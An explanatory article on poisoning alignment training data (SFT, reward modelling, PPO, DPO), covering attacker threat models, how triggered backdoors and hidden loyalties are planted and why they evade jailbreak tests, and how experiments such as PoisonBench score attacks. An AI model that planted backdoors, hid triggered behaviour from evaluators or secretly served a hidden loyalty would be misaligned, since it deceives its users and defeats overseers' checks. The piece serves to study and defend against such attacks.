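# Testing whether alignment training resists poisoned data

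## How alignment training learns from data, and how poisoning differs from jailbreaking

Alignment training comes after pretraining and teaches a language model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. People write answers for the model to imitate, and people compare answers and mark the better one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that third parties often supply this data and that developers cannot always verify its integrity.

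In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a word, a phrase or some other property). A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that makes an already trained model break its safety rules, with no change to its training. How much damage a poisoner can do depends on how each training stage uses its data.

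### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, a network processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers commonly scrape this text from many public sources. Anyone who can publish on the web could therefore supply some of it. The resulting model continues text fluently, but developers have not yet trained it to answer or refuse questions.

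Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) begins that work by training the model to imitate example answers. The best-known public account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote the example answers. The roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage came partly from the contractors and partly from customers using OpenAI's public test interface, with a limit of 200 prompts per customer. Sanderson and colleagues (2026) attack training that follows the same order of stages.

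SFT minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of such examples. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, with parameters $\theta$, seen as a rule for choosing answers. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so unlikely tokens have the most influence on training.

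The formula does not depend on whether $y$ is a good answer, so training treats a harmful demonstration in $D_{\text{SFT}}$ exactly the same as an honest one.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Writing good answers is slow, and people find judging them easier, so the next step collects preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The dataset included about 33,000 prompts. Many poisoning experiments reuse a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In that dataset, the annotator who chose each prompt also ranked its two answers, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) report in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They remark that splitting the two jobs between different people might make the process more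 robust.

Honest annotators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A deliberately false label therefore doesn't stand out much among thousands of honest disagreements.

The developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss as follows (with small changes of notation):

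$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of preference pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer marked as better and $y_l$ is the one marked as worse. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

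Suppose the reward model gives the better answer in a pair a score of 2 and the worse answer a score of 0. The gap is 2, so the model gives the label a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The loss is $-\log 0.88 = 0.13$, which leaves little to learn from this pair. If an annotator flips the label, the same scores give the recorded label a probability of only $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then lowers the loss by raising the worse answer's score and lowering the better answer's.

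The flipped label also moves the scores about seven times as strongly as the honest label does, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.88 for the flipped label and 0.12 for the honest one. The flipped label's effect grows as the reward model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

Without a trigger, correct labels outweigh a small share of false ones. If 5% of the labels on otherwise identical pairs are false, the loss is lowest when the good answer scores $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ higher than the bad one, which is still a wide margin. But if every false label comes with a trigger that no correctly labelled prompt contains, a reward model that can recognise the trigger can fit both groups by scoring the bad answer higher when the trigger is present and the good answer higher when it isn't. The correct labels then don't directly counteract the false ones on prompts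 with the trigger, which is where the attacker needs the scores to be wrong.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy on answers that no person has judged. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the algorithm in most published poisoning tests of it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, all from customers and none with a human label attached. PPO pursues this objective:

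$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ now contains only prompts, and the policy generates the answers $y$. The dot in $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for all possible answers to $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

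The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it saw in training. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy within that region and also stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. For a poisoner it has a side effect, which one can read off the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

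$\pi^*$ is the best policy for a reward function $r$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores 2 points above a rival has its odds against that rival multiplied by about 55. If the reference policy wrote that answer once for every million times it wrote the rival, $\pi^*$ still writes it only about 55 times for every million.

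PPO in practice has a further obstacle for the attacker, since it learns only from answers that the policy actually writes. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT for this sort of reason. The malicious annotator can contribute prompts and mislabel the answers in the preference dataset, but cannot choose what the policy writes during reinforcement learning and cannot label it either. The attacker has to corrupt the judge and then wait for the policy to stumble on the behaviour that the judge now favours. (Some pipelines also take rewards from a program that checks the answer, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. There the weak point is the check.)

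### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. Solve the equation above for the reward, and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

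$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The only new symbol is $s_\theta(x,y)$, an implicit reward that replaces the reward model's score. It is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. The KL penalty has no separate term and enters only through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

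At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69, whether or not its label is flipped. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching the gap of 2 from the earlier example takes a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. Over two answers of 100 tokens each, that is a shift of about 10% in the probability of each token. As before, the gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks against their label, and once training has gone some way, these include flipped pairs.

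In DPO, an attacker's label acts on the policy directly, without the separate reward model that PPO uses. It also acts on the answers in the dataset, whether or not the policy would have written them. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own, so the people who labelled the pairs may have no relationship with the developer. When the SFT model behind such a dataset is unavailable, they train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers. A flipped pair would then affect training twice, once as a demonstration and once as a preference.

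### Attacks on the data and attacks on the finished model

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks on generative models into those made during training and those made after deployment. They define data poisoning by the attacker's control over part of the training data, and a jailbreak as a prompt from the system's own user that is meant to get around restrictions on its output. Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction, learned into the model's weights, to do a particular thing when a particular phrase appears. "Trojan", a common word in this literature, means much the same as "backdoor".

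| | Jailbreak | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker touches | The prompt | Demonstrations, preference labels or other training data |
| When | After deployment | Before or during training |
| Access | Ability to send queries | Control over some of the data; for a backdoor, also a way to get the trigger into the input later |
| How long the effect lasts | One conversation, though the same prompt may work again until the developer blocks it | As long as the weights stay in use, unless later training removes it |
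| Who can notice | The operator, from logs of prompts and answers | Whoever inspects the data; after training, someone who comes upon the trigger |
| Repair | Filters, new instructions or further safety training | Finding the bad data and retraining, or training the behaviour away |

As the last row shows, the two attacks differ most in how hard they are to fix. An operator who learns of a jailbreak has the prompt and can screen for it the same day, though a variant may appear a week later. An operator who learns of a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor which records planted it, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult. They discuss removing records from a trained model in connection with privacy, where the surest method is to retrain from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. The same method applies to poisoned records, but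 the operator must first find them without the help that a person requesting deletion of their own data can give.

The two columns overlap somewhat, because an attacker can also use training against a model that is already deployed. Someone with access to the model's weights, or to a paid fine-tuning service, can train the refusals out of it.

### What jailbreak tests miss

Thorough jailbreak testing is unlikely to catch a backdoor, for a few reasons. A developer might reasonably hope that it would, because jailbreak testers look for inputs that make a model break its safety rules, and a backdoored model does so on some input.

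The attacker designs the model to pass safety tests. Rando and Tramèr list safe behaviour without the trigger among the attacker's goals because it makes detection difficult. The attacker also chooses a rare trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues treat rarity in normal use as a condition for a trojan to work. If a phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

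Besides ordinary prompts, jailbreak testers use prompts that have worked on other models and automated searches for new ones. Jailbreaks often transfer between models because they exploit weaknesses that many models share. A trigger, however, works only on the model that someone trained to respond to it. When Rando and Tramèr added their trigger to prompts for a model with clean training data, it had no effect on how harmful the answers were. There is therefore no reason to expect a collection of past jailbreaks to contain the trigger. An automated search could find it, particularly with access to the weights, but such a search stops at the first input that works, which will usually be an ordinary jailbreak.

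Detecting backdoors is therefore a separate line of work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call detecting poisoned models a longstanding problem and propose a scanner that does not need to know the trigger in advance. It uses these models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples and the unusual patterns that appear inside the network when the trigger is present.

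Even a perfect scanner would assess only one model. Developers would need a different experiment to learn how many false labels a future training run can tolerate, or whether DPO tolerates fewer than PPO. The NIST glossary defines red-teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. Jailbreak red-teaming keeps the model fixed and varies the prompts, while red-teaming the pipeline keeps the training recipe fixed and varies the data. Researchers add a known amount of poison to a known dataset, run the training, run it again on clean data, and compare the two resulting models. The result applies to that particular recipe, including its $\beta$, its number of passes over the data and the order of its stages, and may change when any of these do.

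## Who the attacker is and what they can change

Researchers who deliberately poison a training run imitate a particular attacker, so their result may not apply to attackers with different access. A pipeline that withstands one dishonest annotator could still fail against someone who runs the training software. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker wants and can do.

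A threat model for alignment training specifies what the attacker can edit (prompts, answers, labels, rewards or the training code), how much of it they can edit, what they know about the rest of the pipeline, what they want, and how hidden the result must stay. Small differences in the threat model can determine whether an attack is possible. For instance, an attacker who can change labels but not prompts cannot insert their own trigger and has to use words already in the prompts.

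### Annotators and chatbot users

In Rando and Tramèr's threat model, the annotator compares two answers written by a model without safety training, so the annotator can reward harmful behaviour only if it appears in one of those answers.

The annotator's attack also depends on how the developer uses the data. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts in reinforcement learning, so the trigger appears in the policy's training data. With fresh prompts, the trigger would hardly ever appear, and PPO would have little chance to reinforce the associated behaviour.

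One annotator's share of the data depends on the size of the workforce. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had split the ranking equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of their preference data before the backdoor survived the whole pipeline. Two colluding contractors could have supplied that share for InstructGPT, while a workforce of 1,000 would require 50.

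Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator by taking an existing dataset, adding the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping the labels, so the poisoned examples came in the styles of many honest people. A single real annotator's prompts would probably be less varied, though the annotator could write them specifically for the attack. Choosing carefully which examples to poison may not help much. When Rando and Tramèr let the attacker use a reward model trained on clean data to pick the most harmful conversations, the attack on the reward model worked about as well as it did with random ones.

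Concerns about annotators predate the follow-up work on this experiment. *Poison the well* (2023), an Australian policy paper from the Cyber Security CRC, listed human labelling of datasets alongside data poisoning as an emerging threat.

An ordinary user who rates a chatbot's answers has less power than a paid annotator. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which users add trigger words to their prompts and so influence the preference data a company collects from conversations. These users cannot see the dataset, edit the answers or know whether the company will train on a given conversation.

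A developer can also limit what each user contributes. InstructGPT's customers supplied prompts but no labels, and the cap of 200 prompts limited each customer to about 0.6% of the 33,000 prompts in the preference dataset. But such a cap applies to accounts, so someone with ten accounts could have supplied about 6%. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, and its partners in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand advise organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as any other training data.

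### Dataset publishers and people who post on the web

The publisher of a public preference dataset can write every prompt, answer and label in it. Many published attacks assume this much access, and Entezami and Naseh object that real attackers may not have it. Their objection is a good one for data that a company collects itself, but it has less force when a developer downloads a stranger's dataset, because the stranger does have that access.

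The publisher can't control how a developer uses the dataset after downloading it. The developer chooses the base model, the other data in the mix and the number of training passes. If the publisher has poisoned 5% of the dataset and the dataset makes up a tenth of the mix, only 0.5% of the mix is poisoned.

Developers can compare a downloaded file with a published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) notes in its guidance on AI supply chains that such checks miss any change made before publication. They therefore don't protect against a dishonest publisher, who computes the hash after adding the poison.

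Someone who only posts on the web can affect the pretraining data but cannot label preference pairs or write the developer's demonstrations. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a person could change. They assumed a fairly unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge.

One attack by Carlini and colleagues targets image datasets that contain web addresses and captions but not the images. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different images to people who download the dataset later. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The captions stay the same, so this attacker cannot change labels either. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%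 of LAION-400M, and the trained model then misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots and edit histories to estimate how well an attacker could time an edit and how long it would last. They concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents.

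The 6.5% estimate is a share of Wikipedia's documents, though later papers sometimes cite it as a share of tokens. It effectively assumes that the attacker edits every article once and that nobody intervenes. Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and bans to prevent an attack on that scale, but they add that repeated edits to a few chosen articles could succeed more often. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners repeat the 6.5% figure without these qualifications.

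Wikipedia is also a small part of most training mixes. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, so even the full 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.1% of the Pile. Smaller language editions may be easier targets, because the estimates for them ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

All this is good evidence that an outsider can poison pretraining data cheaply, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can poison alignment data, because preference datasets are usually small enough for publishers to distribute the text itself, and neither attack lets the outsider control the labels.

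### Platforms, suppliers of weights and insiders

Some attackers control the training process as well as the data. Entezami and Naseh study a malicious platform that runs RLHF for its customers. A customer uploads preference pairs, and the platform uses a classifier to find those on a topic it wants to target. It then swaps the better and worse answers in some or all of these pairs before training the reward model. Customers with other tasks get normal results, which makes the platform look trustworthy.

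In the experiment, the customer wants to reduce hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset, and their classifier found hate speech in a quarter of them. They flipped between 25% and 100% of the flagged pairs, which is about 6% to 25% of all 6,192 pairs. They trained small reward models on this data and used them to train three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO.

With all the flagged pairs flipped, a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 65.7% to 59.1% accuracy on the general test set. One based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. A targeted attack should produce mild drops like these on a general test. If a quarter of the test pairs are also about hate speech, and the DistilBERT model reverses its judgements on those but stays as accurate as before on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 58%, close to the measured 59.1%.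 This is only a rough check, since the test set may contain a different share of hate speech.

After PPO, answers from the poisoned models generally scored lower on the clean reward model than answers from the clean runs. Entezami and Naseh report a marked shift even when they flipped only a quarter of the flagged pairs, though the pattern varied between models. The models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the reward model that scored the answers picks the human-preferred one only about two times in three. The results are therefore not strong evidence of misalignment in modern chatbots, and Entezami and Naseh don't claim they are.

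A platform also computes the rewards and updates the weights, so it could tamper with either directly instead of flipping labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence about label flips on a single topic than about the worst that a dishonest platform could do. Entezami and Naseh also consider an attacker who alters an open-source RLHF library. One such library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, and they argue that these tools are so complex that users would find them hard to check. A platform's customers do keep their own copy of the data, and they can test the finished model on the topic they care about.

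A supplier of model weights fully controls the model until its release. The supplier can train in a backdoor by any method, with any amount of poisoned data, and test the result before releasing it. The customer then decides what further training the model gets, and the attack fails if that training removes the behaviour. In its supply-chain guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research that found malicious files on popular model-sharing platforms. Those files contain code that runs when a user loads the model. They show that attackers use this channel, but they are ordinary malware, not models with planted behaviour.

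Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, lists three kinds of possible attacker: company employees, foreign powers with advanced hacking skills, and AI systems that have developed goals of their own. Insiders may be able to reach every stage. They may also know how colleagues audit the model, and so be able to revise the poison until the model passes. Detailed records of the training data would make this harder.

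However, poisoning may not be an insider's easiest option. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely deployed model with another version. An insider who could do that would not need to get poisoned data past the data checks.

### What attackers want

In Rando and Tramèr's work, the attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. This is useful only to someone who can also enter the trigger later. Forethought adds that a company may run separate classifiers to block harmful output, and the trigger would then have to get past those too.

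An attacker who wants a constant bias needs no further access. Entezami and Naseh describe two earlier attacks that taught reward models to favour text about a chosen target, so that the policy expressed a particular sentiment whenever a prompt mentioned it. The target's name acts as a trigger, which ordinary users supply without knowing. They also describe an experiment in which a small number of biased examples made a model prefer formats such as lists, bold text and emojis. People are more likely to come across a bias than a secret trigger, but they may take it for a quirk of the training data.

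Some attackers may want the model to be less safe for everyone. They can flip labels at random, without a trigger, as Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) did in tests of DPO. This is the hardest goal to hide, because ordinary safety tests measure what the attacker has damaged. The correct labels also counteract the false ones.

A more ambitious attack gives the model a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly advances the interests of a person or group while appearing to serve its users. It may do this all the time or only after it receives a password. Forethought worries that such a model could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. Its note treats this as a future danger that becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. The note also suggests that behavioural tests of a current model could probably catch a loyalty that operates without a password.

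### Official guidance and real cases

Governments have begun to treat alignment data as something to secure. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended digital signatures for datasets used in fine-tuning, alignment and RLHF. Under their guidance, whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and a permanent log of changes should prevent any one party from altering data unnoticed.

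These measures would hinder an insider or a hacker who changes labels after collection, and would help trace a bad label, once found, to its source. They would not stop a dishonest annotator, because the annotator's signature on a false label would be genuine. The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a deployed model's performance are more likely to come from an attack, and gradual ones from ordinary changes in the data. That rule of thumb works poorly for backdoors, which cause no visible change until someone enters the trigger.

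Real cases of data poisoning are harder to find than warnings about it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four prominent cases, but two of them are research. In one, Carlini and colleagues poisoned neither LAION nor Wikipedia, because they returned error messages from the domains they bought and made no edits. The other is a 2018 study about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

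The other two cases involve real manipulation. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay rapidly changed its behaviour through their conversations. This is the nearest precedent for an attack through user feedback, although Tay came years before chatbots trained with RLHF. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, has placed content in sources such as Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network.

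A chatbot that cites a website may have found it through a live search, which involves no training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a false article ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Despite the title of Schneier's piece, that is probably too fast for the article to have entered their training data.

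Broader claims come with little detail. The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors, but its summary is AI-generated and does not specify a training stage. The Australian Signals Directorate writes in its supply-chain guidance that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data", and attributes this to joint reporting on AI data security. If that reporting is the May 2025 guidance, the support is weak, because that document describes poisoning as a viable threat without naming an attack.

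None of these sources documents a real attack on the preference labels or safety demonstrations behind a deployed language model, but that is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Carlini and colleagues could search for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and they found no malicious ones. False preference labels leave no comparable trace because honest annotators often disagree. But attackers may have little reason to poison this data while jailbreaks take less effort. The experiments can show what an attack would do, but they can't estimate how likely one is.

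| Attacker | Stage reached | Can change | Cannot change | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Reward modelling or DPO; also SFT if they write demonstrations | Their own prompts and labels | The answers on offer, or what the policy writes during reinforcement learning | Triggered harmful compliance |
| Chatbot user | Preference data from conversations | Their own prompts and ratings | The answers, or the company's choice of conversations | Constant bias or a trigger |
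| Dataset publisher | SFT, reward modelling or DPO | Every prompt, answer and label in the dataset | The rest of the mix, the base model or the training settings | Constant bias or a trigger |
| Web poster | Pretraining | Pages they own or can edit | Preference labels, demonstrations or later training | Constant bias or a trigger |
| RLHF platform | Reward modelling and reinforcement learning | Labels, rewards, code and weights | The customer's own copy of the data and own tests | Loss of safety on a chosen topic |
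| Supplier of weights | Everything before release | The whole model | The customer's later training | A backdoor that survives further training |
| Insider | Potentially every stage | Data and code, and sometimes weights | Records and audits that colleagues control | Hidden loyalty |

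## How a poisoning test is designed and scored

Once researchers have chosen an attacker to imitate, most of them run much the same experiment:

1. They take a dataset that they assume is clean and set some prompts aside for testing.
2. They alter a fixed part of the remaining data as the attacker would.
3. They run the training stages on the altered data. With the same settings, they also train a second model, the clean twin, on the unaltered data.
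4. They give both models the test prompts, with and without the trigger.

Running every stage matters because later training can suppress behaviour planted in an earlier stage. Repeating runs also matters because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained each of their main pretraining set-ups three times with different random seeds.

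The design gives four results to compare. The table shows them for two reward models that Rando and Tramèr trained, one on clean preference pairs and one on a set with 5% poison. Each figure is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Poisoned model | 74.4% | 28.2% |

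The clean twin must also be tested with the trigger, because a trigger can change behaviour by itself. An odd string at the end of a prompt may disrupt any model's answers, and a demand for a frank answer may work as a mild jailbreak. Here the trigger lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 46.2 points, to 28%, while the twin's rose by 0.2 points, so the poison accounts for the whole drop. If the twin's accuracy had also fallen to 28%, the poison would not have been the cause. Without the trigger, the poisoned model is about as accurate as its twin, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it.

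### What each measure misses

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the model does what the attacker wanted on test inputs that contain the trigger. To judge success, Sanderson and colleagues inspected the answers by hand, while Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify them as compliance or refusal, so the same ASR in both papers may not mean equally harmful answers. The ASR also counts cases where the model would have done what the attacker wanted without the poison, unless the researchers subtract them.

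Clean accuracy is how often the model still behaves correctly without the trigger, and it often covers only the behaviour under study. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger makes the model switch from English to German, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs in which it doesn't switch. A model could score perfectly on this and still be worse at arithmetic than before, so the researchers also ran standard capability tests on their fine-tuned models. They found little difference between poisoned and clean ones.

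Near-trigger accuracy is the same check with strings that resemble the trigger. It shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or a looser pattern, but it can't rule out activation by an untested string.

The table above shows reward-model accuracy under the trigger. Random guessing would give 50%, and anything lower means that the reward model usually scores the worse answer higher. Accuracy counts small and large scoring mistakes equally, so Rando and Tramèr also compared the gaps between scores, and found that the mistakes grew larger as the poisoning rate rose. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the final policy's behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, accuracy under the trigger had already fallen to 42.5%, but the backdoor survived PPO only when the rate reached about 5%.

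To assess the policy itself, Rando and Tramèr scored its answers with a separate reward model trained on clean data. They collected the policy's answers to each of 224 test prompts, both with and without the trigger. Before scoring, they removed the trigger from the prompts so that only the answers could affect the score.

These scores capture degrees of harm that a yes-or-no count would miss. However, the reward model picks the preferred answer in only 73% of pairs, so it is better at comparing averages than at judging single answers. It was also trained to judge only harmlessness. In the published samples, the policies trained with 10% poison gave only an ellipsis in response to several harmful prompts that lacked the trigger. Such an answer is harmless but useless, and a steady average score on clean prompts would not reveal the problem.

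### Poisoning rates and what they are a share of

Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes and put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, into each one's pretraining data. Larger models received more clean data, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The poisoning rate was about 20 times lower for the larger model, but the attacker did the same work and the backdoor took hold in both. Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse a poisoning attack by the number of poisoned examples it needs rather than their share of the data, because the number largely determined success in their experiments.

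Researchers also differ in which fine-tuning examples they use as the base for the poisoning rate. Sanderson and colleagues used 24,500 examples for SFT, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. They calculate the poisoning rate as a share of the refusal examples only, so a rate of 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the SFT data.

An attacker can also have a lot of influence even when the overall poisoning rate is low. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, they included one correct refusal for every poisoned example. Adding harmless data lowered the overall poisoning rate, but the attacker still controlled half of the examples involving harmful requests. Few real annotators would have that much influence over a company's safety data.

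### PoisonBench: two attacks on 22 models

A test on one or two models can't separate the strength of an attack from the quirks of those models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on clean data and then with DPO on poisoned preference pairs.

In the first task, content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name or topic (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) when the trigger is present. The researchers poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference dataset by having another language model work the target into the preferred answers. That is about 4,800 pairs, more than twice as many as the 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which was a percentage of only the harmlessness part of the dataset.

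In the second task, alignment deterioration, the attacker wants the trigger to lower one of four qualities in the model's answers: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. The researchers swapped the labels in 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately on these four qualities. They chose pairs whose answers were close in overall quality, which makes the swaps harder to notice.

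The two scores for content injection are attack success (AS) and stealth (SS):

$$\text{AS} = f^{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \big|f^{\text{no trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

$f^{\text{trigger}}$ and $f^{\text{no trigger}}$ are the shares of the poisoned model's answers that mention the target, with and without the trigger. $f^{\text{clean}}$ is the share for the clean twin. For example, the clean version of Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 answers, and the poisoned version did so in 485 when the trigger was present. Its attack success is 5.67% − 0.06%, or 5.61%. For alignment deterioration, attack success is instead the drop in the average score that a public reward model gives the answers. Both formulas use a single figure for the clean twin, so they don't show how the trigger affects it. This hardly matters for mentions of Tesla, but it could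 matter for alignment deterioration, because an irrelevant phrase at the end of a prompt could make any model slightly less helpful.

| Task | Target | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Tesla | 0.4 (Yi-1.5-9b) | 77.4 (Qwen-2.5-14b) |
| | Trump | 1.3 (Phi-2) | 95.9 (Llama-2-7b) |
| | Starbucks | 0.4 (OLMo-1b) | 97.5 (Qwen-1.5-14b) |
| | Immigration | 0.1 (Yi-1.5-9b) | 82.3 (Qwen-1.5-14b) |
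| Alignment deterioration | Helpfulness | 21.2 (OLMo-7b) | 57.7 (Llama-3.1-8b) |
| | Truthfulness | 1.9 (Qwen-2.5-0.5b) | 20.1 (Qwen-2.5-32b) |
| | Honesty | 0.2 (Yi-1.5-6b) | 11.6 (Qwen-2.5-14b) |
| | Following instructions | 15.3 (OLMo-1b) | 47.5 (Qwen-2.5-32b) |

Content injection worked almost perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others. Its success also depended on the target, with Llama-2-7b mentioning Trump nearly every time but Tesla only about 4% of the time. Alignment deterioration made every model less helpful but affected honesty much less.

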